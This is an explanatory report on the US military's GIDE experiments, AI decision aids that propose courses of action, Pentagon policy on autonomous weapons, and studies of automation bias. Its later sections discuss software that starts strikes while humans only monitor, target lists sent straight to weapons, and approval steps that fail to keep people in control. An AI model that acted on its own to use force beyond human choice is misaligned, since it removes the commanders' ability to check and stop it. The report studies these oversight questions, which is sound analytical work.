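# The Global Information Dominance Experiments and human judgment in military command

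## What the experiments are and how their software produces options

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) are a series of US military trials that began in December 2020. They test software that shares data between headquarters, warns of threats and proposes plans to senior commanders. The main participants are the combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that run American military operations. Seven cover a region each, such as the Pacific, and the other four cover a function, such as transport. The software provides decision support, meaning that it informs, ranks or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. A single tool of this kind is called a decision aid. Much of the work concerns courses of action, which are candidate plans that a staff puts to a commander, each with its forces, timing and expected effects.

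GIDE serves a larger Pentagon effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which aims to connect sensors, commanders and forces across the services and with allies. According to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the effort is meant to address "swivel chair" analysis. Data reaches an operations centre through many separate systems and screens, and analysts copy it by hand into another system before anyone can use it. This is slow and leaves the data in a form that AI tools cannot easily work on.

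### How the series grew

The experiments began at Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America, under Gen. Glen VanHerck, who argued that earlier information would give leaders more time to decide. GIDE 1, in December 2020, was a tabletop exercise with four other commands. Staff fed old signals intelligence and satellite imagery of force movements to an algorithm, which generated the adversary's possible courses of action and recommended American responses, according to Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Developing, Testing AI Tools To Implement JADC2* (2021). GIDE 2 followed in March 2021. Before the event, Breaking Defense expected it to involve nine commands and last six days. U.S. Northern Command (2021) later reported that it took place on March 22 and 23 with leaders from all 11 commands, alongside a live air defence exercise.

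GIDE 3 ran from July 8 to 15, 2021, and again involved every command. A friendly force faced a mock enemy at a training centre in Michigan, and participants there and in Florida shared data through a cloud network, Air Force Magazine reported. The AI in the first three rounds worked mostly on historical data. Col. David Morgan, who oversaw experiments at Northern Command, told the magazine that GIDE 4, then planned for the following spring, would use the AI in real time.

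The Pentagon then gave the series to its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which relaunched it with the Joint Staff as GIDE 5 in January 2023. *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (Dietlin, 2023) reported that the office planned four rounds that year. The office wanted to find the policy, security and connectivity barriers that stop commands from sharing data, and to show that AI could improve work ranging from deterrence to targeting. GIDE 6 ran from June 5 to July 26, 2023, much longer than earlier rounds. By April 2025, GAO had counted 12 events, roughly one every three months.

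The thirteenth took place that same month, alongside a large Army exercise in the Pacific. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025), the CDAO listed among its successes the use of several outside companies' generative AI tools in existing military work. A defence official would not name the makers or the uses, but confirmed plans for GIDE 14. By then the office had also announced GIDE X, a set of smaller exercises between the main rounds. Lindsey Sheppard, the official in charge, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that these would solve individual systems integration problems beforehand, so that a full GIDE round could concentrate on tools that users would keep afterwards.

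It is harder to establish whether GIDE still runs. In July 2026 the CDAO's *CJADC2* web page still described it as "Held quarterly", but a standing description is weak evidence that any particular round took place. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, described its projects at length to a House subcommittee in May 2026, but Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, does not mention GIDE. The series may have continued without publicity, or other projects may have absorbed it.

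The office's change of name also leaves it unclear whether GIDE continues, but gives no reason to think that it has ended. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon redesignated the CDAO as the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026 and promised that existing programmes would continue "uninterrupted". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the change follows a September executive order, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and defines the new term as covering the same technology. The renaming has coincided with a loss of public information. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website lists only two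 officials and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs its largest command software programme.

### From data to a course of action

Breaking Defense described the functions of the three decision aids in GIDE 2. Pathfinder combines radar data into one picture of the air around North America. An "information dominance" tool adds satellite imagery and intercepted signals, from under the sea to high orbit, to show what a competitor is doing day to day. A cross-command collaboration tool puts the results on a shared three-dimensional map. Northern Command's own account gives three product names, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, but does not match them to these functions, so any pairing would be a guess.

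The software first merges data from many sources. Pathfinder takes raw feeds from every military and civil aviation radar in the United States and Canada. The other tools draw on commercial satellites, social media and secret sources. Data about one's own side matters just as much, because a plan that relies on unavailable aircraft is useless. In GIDE 2, planners could see which Air Force aircraft were ready to fly without telephoning to ask. For GIDE 3, the Army connected Vantage, its main data platform, which holds the location, readiness and quantity of its units and equipment. *Army Vantage Supports Global Information Dominance Experiment 3* (Christ, 2021) reported that commands used Vantage to weigh courses of action against the forces available.

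Next the software compares current activity at a place with the normal "pattern of life" there and raises an alert when the two differ. Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who planned the first three experiments, gave Air Force Magazine the example of a change in the number of vehicles at an adversary's bomber base over 24 hours. An analyst then compares the alert with other intelligence and judges whether it means anything. This is the first point at which a person can stop an error, but analysts are prompted to review only the activity that the software flags.

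The third step, producing options, differs from tool to tool. Pathfinder had a narrow use in GIDE 2. Bombers playing the enemy would fly toward North America, and the software would recommend which fighters or other assets to send, updating its list as the situation changed and showing how long each response would take. Strohmeyer did not explain to Breaking Defense how the software weighs speed against the chance of a successful intercept. GIDE 3 added Matchmaker, a tool from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the bodies that later merged into the CDAO. FedScoop described it as a means of creating defensive options, and it was used in the last stage of the experiment, which dealt with crisis and conflict. For deterrence, however, Strohmeyer described people from several commands working out the options together after seeing the warning. The term "AI-generated course of action"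 therefore describes only part of what happened in GIDE.

The commands then discuss the options in a shared workspace, where they all see the same map and alerts. Strohmeyer said that commands previously did not work together on a problem until it had reached the Secretary of Defense or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer. In GIDE 1, they began working together at the lowest staff level.

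Finally, a commander chooses. In GIDE 3, Strohmeyer told Air Force Magazine, machines supplied the options and humans still made the decisions. For GIDE 6, CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Sixth Global Information Dominance* (2023) quotes its then chief, Craig Martell, on "human-in-the-loop decisions". The requirements for CJADC2 are less clear about who chooses. In October 2024 the team in charge of it listed 12 functions that its systems should perform. One of them, as GAO reproduces it, is to generate relevant courses of action and "select optimal courses", which could mean picking a shortlist for a commander or making more of the decision itself.

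### The Panama Canal case

GIDE 3 illustrates these steps, though only part of it is on the public record. Air University's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* lists the experiment's three stages as early warning, contested logistics, and options for crisis and conflict. Contested logistics means moving forces and supplies while an adversary interferes with the routes. VanHerck mentioned the canal in an interview for Breaking Defense's *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools* (2021), introducing it with "say, for example". The Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) reports that he named it again at a press briefing two weeks later, as the sort of supply line that was under challenge in the scenarios, but withheld the specifics because much of the experiment was classified. The canal may have been in the scenarios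 or may only have been an example of such a route.

The GIDE team drew its warnings from 120 days of geopolitical events. Army readiness data was connected and current. The scenario focused on the Pacific and began before any fighting with an adversary of comparable strength. VanHerck claimed that if the canal became unavailable, the tools would let commanders very quickly discuss the impact, create options for bypassing the canal and assess the risk.

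The rest has to be supposition. Suppose a brigade's equipment is at sea, bound from the Gulf coast to the Pacific, when the software flags an unusual number of ships queuing at the canal. An analyst checks the imagery and finds that a lock has stopped working. The staff, helped by the software, sets out three courses of action: send the ships round South America, turn them back and move the equipment by rail to a Pacific port, or fly the most urgent part and let the rest arrive late. Transportation Command says its aircraft have other commitments. Southern Command, whose region includes the canal, estimates how long the repair will take. Indo-Pacific Command says which units it needs soonest, and the planners revise the options while everyone watches the same screen. A senior commander then picks one, or the Secretary of Defense does if the commands cannot agree.

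Even in this simple version, the last step depends heavily on the first. If the database wrongly lists the railcars as available, the software will classify the rail plan as feasible, and the plan will look feasible to the three commands and the person choosing because they are using the same data.

### Maven, Agent Network and the tool of June 2026

Much of what Northern Command tried out in 2021 is now in everyday use as the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled command software, which Palantir Technologies built. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video and engineers trained models to pick out objects of interest for them. Stanley told the House subcommittee that the models worked but were not enough, because the analysts were still moving between eight disconnected screens and putting the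 results into slides. The present system therefore brings together the data, the map and the staff's working procedures. By May 2026 it had over 50,000 users and served the President, and US forces had used it heavily in that year's campaign against Iran. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data.

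GIDE has a limited connection with Maven. Project Maven helped to support the prototypes before GIDE 2 and was a partner in GIDE 3, after which, Morgan said, it developed new features with users across the department. Northern Command has since begun moving to the Maven Smart System to share live data with other commands, Aviation Week reported. These links don't make Maven a product of GIDE, and Stanley's history of the software, which runs from 2017 to the Iran campaign, doesn't mention the experiments. Some officials told GAO they worried that the Pentagon was becoming dependent on one contractor's AI software because the CDAO was using it in its experiments. GAO does not name the contractor, so the passage does not establish that it was Palantir.

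The record is firmer for other products. The CDAO used GIDE to test a prototype "edge data mesh", a network of small nodes that keeps data moving when communications are poor. It then awarded Anduril Industries a production agreement for the mesh, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril Secures $100M Award to Scale Tactical Data Mesh System* (2024). Some of the nodes stayed in the Pacific for operational use after GIDE 13. *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that the "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, which the Pentagon announced in February 2024, also grew out of GIDE. Both products mainly move and join data, so GIDE's best-documented legacy lies in the first of the steps from data to decision, and much less in generating options.

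The newest projects are meant to generate options directly. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, which the CDAO launched with Indo-Pacific Command, concerns AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. According to the CDAO's *Organization* web page, the plan is to establish a framework for agents and then deploy the first targeting agents within a year. On June 28 Tucker (2026) reported on a tool of this type in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The speed in the title is a goal for the tool, not a test result. The article also reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

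GIDE and Agent Network share a purpose and some participants, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. The CDAO ran both, and Indo-Pacific Command took part in GIDE from the first experiment. Neither Stanley nor the CDAO, in its description of Agent Network, credits GIDE with any part in the project. The technology also differs. Pathfinder's ranked list of fighters to launch resembles the output of an agent that proposes targets, but the tools of 2021 mostly fused data and flagged changes for people to act on.

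### Speed and quality

There is little public evidence about the quality of GIDE's options, and nearly all of it concerns speed or volume. When the series restarted in 2023, Strohmeyer announced "a metrics-based approach" to assessing it, and the announcement of GIDE 6 referred to those metrics, but neither statement included a figure.

GAO's review is the closest thing to an outside assessment. Its auditors worked from December 2022 to April 2025 and met officials from all 11 commands. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told them that the number of targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours had risen tenfold after it adopted data-sharing and processing tools demonstrated in a GIDE event. In another case, the CDAO joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether supplies would support a course of action, and adjust it. Before that, planners gathered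 operational and logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides.

The logistics result is more persuasive evidence of better decisions than the tenfold figure, because it describes a check that catches bad plans. The tenfold figure comes from the command that uses the tools, and it measures throughput. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, a command that goes from handling 100 a day to 1,000 will go from two mistakes a day to twenty, unless the tools also lower the error rate or people find more of the errors. GAO gives no error rate from before or after. It also found that the Pentagon had no framework for measuring progress toward CJADC2 and that the lessons of GIDE had not spread widely, so other units risked solving the same problems again. The department agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly agreed with the third, on the framework.

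The Air Force has run experiments that bear more directly on plans. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, bring together military operators and software developers. Each of the early sprints dealt with a single kind of decision. Nellis Air Force Base, in Nevada, described the 2025 series as testing and refining AI's potential in battle management. A sprint in July 2026 used an unclassified setting so that developers could work faster, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). The sprints are separate from GIDE and concern tactical battle managers more than four-star commanders, so their results do not necessarily apply to GIDE.

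In May 2026 the Air Force ran MASH, a two-week experiment that combined several decisions (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Six company teams and one military team built software for three linked functions. Given a target like a hostile radar, the software first recommends possible effects, such as jamming or destroying it. For each effect, it then ranks the aircraft, cyber tools or other capabilities that could deliver it. Finally, it turns each ranked pair of effect and capability into a course of action by adding the support it would need, which for an air strike might include tankers and escorts. A common program passed data between the companies' tools, and operators saw the same interface whichever tool was running. This arrangement makes a weak tool easy to replace, but it also means that a poor ranking in the second step can end up in a complete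 and plausible plan.

The speed claim from MASH comes from one officer, Capt. Adam Sochia, who said that a week earlier a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed "five or six". Sochia then described the gain as five or more *additional* taskings in the time of one, which is slightly larger. Either would be a large improvement, but the comparison is with the same team a week earlier. In that week the operators had gained practice, and the developers, sitting directly behind them, had been changing the software to suit them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in both the volume and the quality of the courses of action in the second week. Henley does not give the share of plans that would have worked, for the software or for people working without it, and the operators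 who assessed the tools were also the ones using them.

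## What US policy requires of human judgment

The Pentagon has two main policies on AI. The AI Ethical Principles of 2020 apply to any AI the department uses, but they are short and general. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is far more detailed but covers only weapons. Software that recommends these plans to a commander is therefore subject to the principles but, in most cases, not to the directive.

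### The five ethical principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) repeats them. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None mentions planning software, but the Panama Canal example, in which a database wrongly listed railcars as available, helps show what each would require of it.

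Under the "responsible" principle, personnel must use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. A commander who approved the rail plan would have to answer for it and could not blame the software. The officials who put the software into service would have to answer for that decision.

To meet the "equitable" principle, the department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. A planning tool can be biased towards one type of plan, though people usually discuss bias in AI as unfair treatment of social groups. For example, a tool built mostly on records of exercises in which the trains ran on time might consistently overrate plans that rely on rail.

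Traceability would help most in exposing the railcar error. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including methods and data sources they can audit. An officer should therefore be able to find out which database supplied the railcar figure, how old the figure was and how much it affected the ranking. Generative AI makes this harder because the explanation a language model generates for a recommendation does not always match how it produced the recommendation.

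The "reliable" principle requires the department to define a tool's uses explicitly and to test the tool for those uses throughout its life. Testing how well Pathfinder picks fighters to meet incoming bombers would not show how well it could plan a brigade's move. General-purpose models fit this principle poorly because much of their value comes from uses nobody listed in advance.

Finally, a "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it doesn't behave as intended. A planning tool is easy to switch off, but it is harder to withdraw a bad plan that three commands have begun to carry out, or to plan without the tool if the staff is out of practice.

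The principles leave much to discretion. They do not set an acceptable error rate or designate anyone to approve a decision aid before a headquarters starts using it.

### The principles after January 2026

The principles still appear to be in force, although the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 redefined "Responsible AI", the department's name for its effort to put them into practice. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, Responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. But GAO still describes Responsible AI as the approach that implements the ethical principles, and its history of the department's guidance includes no decision to withdraw them. Directive 3000.09 also incorporates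 the principles, so they bind weapon programmes while the 2023 text remains in force.

Implementation has been slow. Of the 64 efforts in a 2022 plan, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials attributed the gap to other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. The services and agencies do much of the oversight themselves, but three people is still a small central staff. The staff shortage matters more for decision aids than for weapons, which have a separate review process.

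Hegseth also wants to remove the limits that vendors place on their models. On January 9 he told the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The argument for this is that commanders answer to the law and to elected leaders, so a company should not be able to add its own restrictions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes a related argument that, because forces rely on these systems, no company should be able to disable or materially alter one without the government's knowledge and approval. The "any lawful use" policy was central to the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

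*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the presidential memorandum by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that nobody has resolved who decides what is "lawful," and would give that authority to Congress. Removing vendors' limits also makes the Pentagon's own rules more important, and for a planning tool those are mainly the five principles.

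### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It governs lethal and non-lethal weapons from design and purchase through testing and use in combat, and it binds the combatant commands. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

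Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some of these weapons have a supervisor who can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. It may search for potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the chosen ones and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets are chosen.

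The difference therefore depends on who selects the target. A specific group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. An operator who names a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find tanks of that model has not selected a specific group.

Both types of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations, this was deliberate because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. On a ship under missile attack, people may exercise nearly all of their judgment in deciding whether, where and for how long to switch on the defences.

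The standard does not require a person to approve each target. The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further human intervention and explains how to get one approved. Officials sometimes describe the standard as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official in June 2026 as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may be a fair description of practice.

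The design rules that accompany the standard are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do under realistic conditions. The directive does not extend these rules to decision aids, though most of them would suit one equally well.

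### Review, exemptions and changes since 2012

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials twice, before formal development begins and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and the operators' training meet both requirements in practice. A weapon that changes enough to fall outside its approval, for example through new algorithms or a different set of targets, has to go through the process again.

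"Fielding" means operational use and excludes experiments. Trying out an autonomous weapon in a GIDE round would not by itself require the second approval.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
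- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet the judgment standard and pass the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in an urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so a weapon rushed into service must still allow for appropriate human judgment.

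The 2023 revision changed less than the attention it received might suggest. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled it, told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), that it was "not a major policy change". It added a working group to support the reviews and brought in the ethical principles, which did not exist in 2012. It also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense made it easier to develop something like an armed robot dog. The 2012 definition, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted when it came out, refers to a "human operator", and the new one only to an "operator". This change is probably not cause for alarm, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

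### Three cases at the boundary

Software that only recommends a plan applies no force and is not a weapon system on its own, so the directive's last exclusion applies to it. But the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary and does not specify how closely software must be connected to a weapon before it becomes part of one.

The directive clearly does not apply to logistics recommendations, such as software advice to move a brigade's equipment by rail. Even if the advice is bad and many lives depend on the equipment arriving, only the ethical principles and the ordinary duties of command apply.

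Suppose next that the software gives an officer a ranked list of 40 targets, and the officer picks six and orders aircraft to strike them. The directive covers any guided weapons the aircraft carry and treats them as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the targets. It is less clear whether the directive covers the software that made the list. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to point out possible targets to an operator, so it would cover a list-making program built into a weapon, but would not require senior review. The same program running at a headquarters, on a system like Maven, would probably fall outside the directive. Either way, the classification assumes that the officer really selects the six targets, but it would stay the same if the officer simply approved whatever was at the top of the list.

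In the third case, the software sends the list straight to the weapon and nobody chooses the targets. The software and weapon together select and engage targets without an operator, which meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, so they would need senior review unless an exemption applied. But a programme office could assess the missile separately. The missile alone is not autonomous, because it does not select targets. It is also not semi-autonomous, because an operator has to be a person and no person chose its target. The directive's definitions therefore cover this case only if the software counts as part of the weapon.

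*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the new directive should settle the point. It would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether the agent is inside a munition or runs as the software that commands one. The paper argues that the existing test already depends on what a system does, and that officials limit it to drones and missiles only out of habit. The proposed definition would close the gap in the third case but would not cover the ranked list, since that software selects nothing without the officer. In places the paper goes further and includes any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a great deal of planning software. The narrower definition is easier to defend, because the broader one could require two approvals by three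 senior officials for a program that schedules trains.

A Just Security contributor thinks the definitions need only an update, and would start by clarifying the existing terms. In one example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but twenty minutes after the sighting, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not explain whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one or whether the commander's original choice has lapsed. The contributor also finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall. The 2023 text is clearer than this suggests about software that only proposes them, which falls outside it, but is unclear about software that proposes and then acts.

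### The rewrite of 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the standard of appropriate human judgment. It emphasizes accountability, which stays with commanders and heads of agencies, and AI that people can monitor and correct.

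Another clause may matter more for tools like those in GIDE. It calls for a policy, also within 90 days, on the use of AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used to command military forces. That policy could cover decision aids that the directive does not.

No new version of the directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the work without announcing it, so for now outsiders can judge only the 2023 text. Meanwhile, the department has continued work on a new headquarters for drones and robotics, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set a target of October 2027 for the command's initial operation. The milestones Vincent lists do not include the directive.

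Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried in June that the department would "move so fast" that it would set policy without thinking through the consequences. He wrote to Hegseth to ask what the rewrite would include, but had received no answer when NOTUS published its report. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, was less worried, reasoning that the directive had to be updated as the technology changed and that the military has its own reasons to want weapons that work. But Horowitz also warned, in the joint article with Nguyen, that everything depended on the substance of the update. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expected any policy to be out of date within six months and wanted it to take account of what adversaries were building. An annual review partly addresses Rounds's concern about outdated policy, but does little to address Gallego's if the results are not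 disclosed.

Targeting doctrine, the guidance that staffs follow when they choose and attack targets, is also changing. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that a revised version envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. The directive does not apply if the software turns a satellite to take a second look at a convoy. But if the software starts an attack that a person can only interrupt, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which needs both senior approvals unless it is exempt. Monitoring also means that a strike goes ahead if the officer is too busy or unsure to act, whereas a strike that needs approval would not.

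Views within the military also differ on how far to go with AI. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, has called for care. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes between AI that supports the use of force and AI that controls it. This distinction separates the ranked list from the list that goes straight to a weapon, and it is easier to explain than the directive's definitions. It works less well for monitoring, where the software is in control until someone intervenes.

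The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on June 10. According to Liang, the draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. Autonomous weapons would need a way for people to supervise and stop them, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to pick nuclear targets. The Pentagon proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would oversee the testing.

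The most important provision for decision aids, as reported by NOTUS, would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the standard from weapons to plans, including the ranked target list. The draft does not define that judgment, so a commander could still comply by glancing at the list and signing. Horowitz, who was not worried about the rewrite, saw this as the area where Congress could make a difference.

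The bill had apparently not become law by the end of November. The Senate draft would require a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's memo of November 30 still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for the new headquarters. The planning clause also may not survive negotiations between the two chambers. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave most of the detail to the department.

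## Whether commanders can check what the software recommends

A commander who approves a plan can catch only the mistakes that time and the available information allow. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that tools for ranking courses of action get little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that they preserve human control. The main reason to doubt that presumption is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

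This definition covers two kinds of mistake. A staff makes an error of commission when it acts on a wrong recommendation, such as the plan to move a brigade's equipment on railcars that aren't available. It makes an error of omission when it fails to act because no alert appeared. If the software had never flagged the ships queuing at the Panama Canal, the staff might have learned of the broken lock too late to use any of its three plans. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to review.

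### How the software shapes the choice

The software may choose which plans a commander sees, rank them and give each a confidence score. A commander who rejects the top plan still chooses from a list that may leave out the best one. The scores can also mislead, because a score of 94 per cent could mean that 94 out of 100 similar recommendations turned out to be right, or only that the model rated this one highly on its own scale.

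An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's software, with a confidence score of 0.94. A team the commander has never met spent sixteen hours assembling the intelligence behind it. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Nobody could check sixteen hours of work in that time, so the commander is judging whether to trust the team and its software. Planning at a combatant command is usually slower, but even with a whole afternoon, a four-star officer can't check a plan without access to the data behind it.

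### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds and ten test rounds. In most of the test rounds, an adviser then offered its own identification, which the person could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

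People least familiar with AI had an estimated 19 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29 per cent at middle levels of familiarity and fell to 22 per cent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often its advice misled them.

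A later experiment measured how often people follow an AI's advice when it is wrong. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against a guide, the AI's advice was right about half the time. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

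The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but it seems to include many trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to change the answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516.

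The same problem would make the 8.3 per cent an underestimate of missed errors. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet would keep the wrong answer, and the analysis would count this as correctly rejecting bad advice. In a headquarters, software could be as dangerous when it confirms a mistake the staff has already made as when it introduces a new one.

These results apply only loosely to senior staffs. The cadets were about 22 years old and chose between two answers with a guide to the right one. A commander comparing three ways to move a brigade has no such guide and may never learn whether a rejected plan would have worked better. The researchers also fixed the advice in advance, whereas a current language model can generate arguments for its recommendation and replies to objections. The experiment could not test omissions, because participants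 could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Accidents with air defence systems give some idea of what happens under real pressure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can be set to fire without human input unless someone stops them, but the two services took different approaches to using them.

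The Army tended to trust the Patriot missile system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics faulted the Army's training for relying on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

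John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years and wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. According to Breaking Defense, the two shootdowns came from only 11 launches, and the second happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. This suggests that adding an approval step may not fix the problem.

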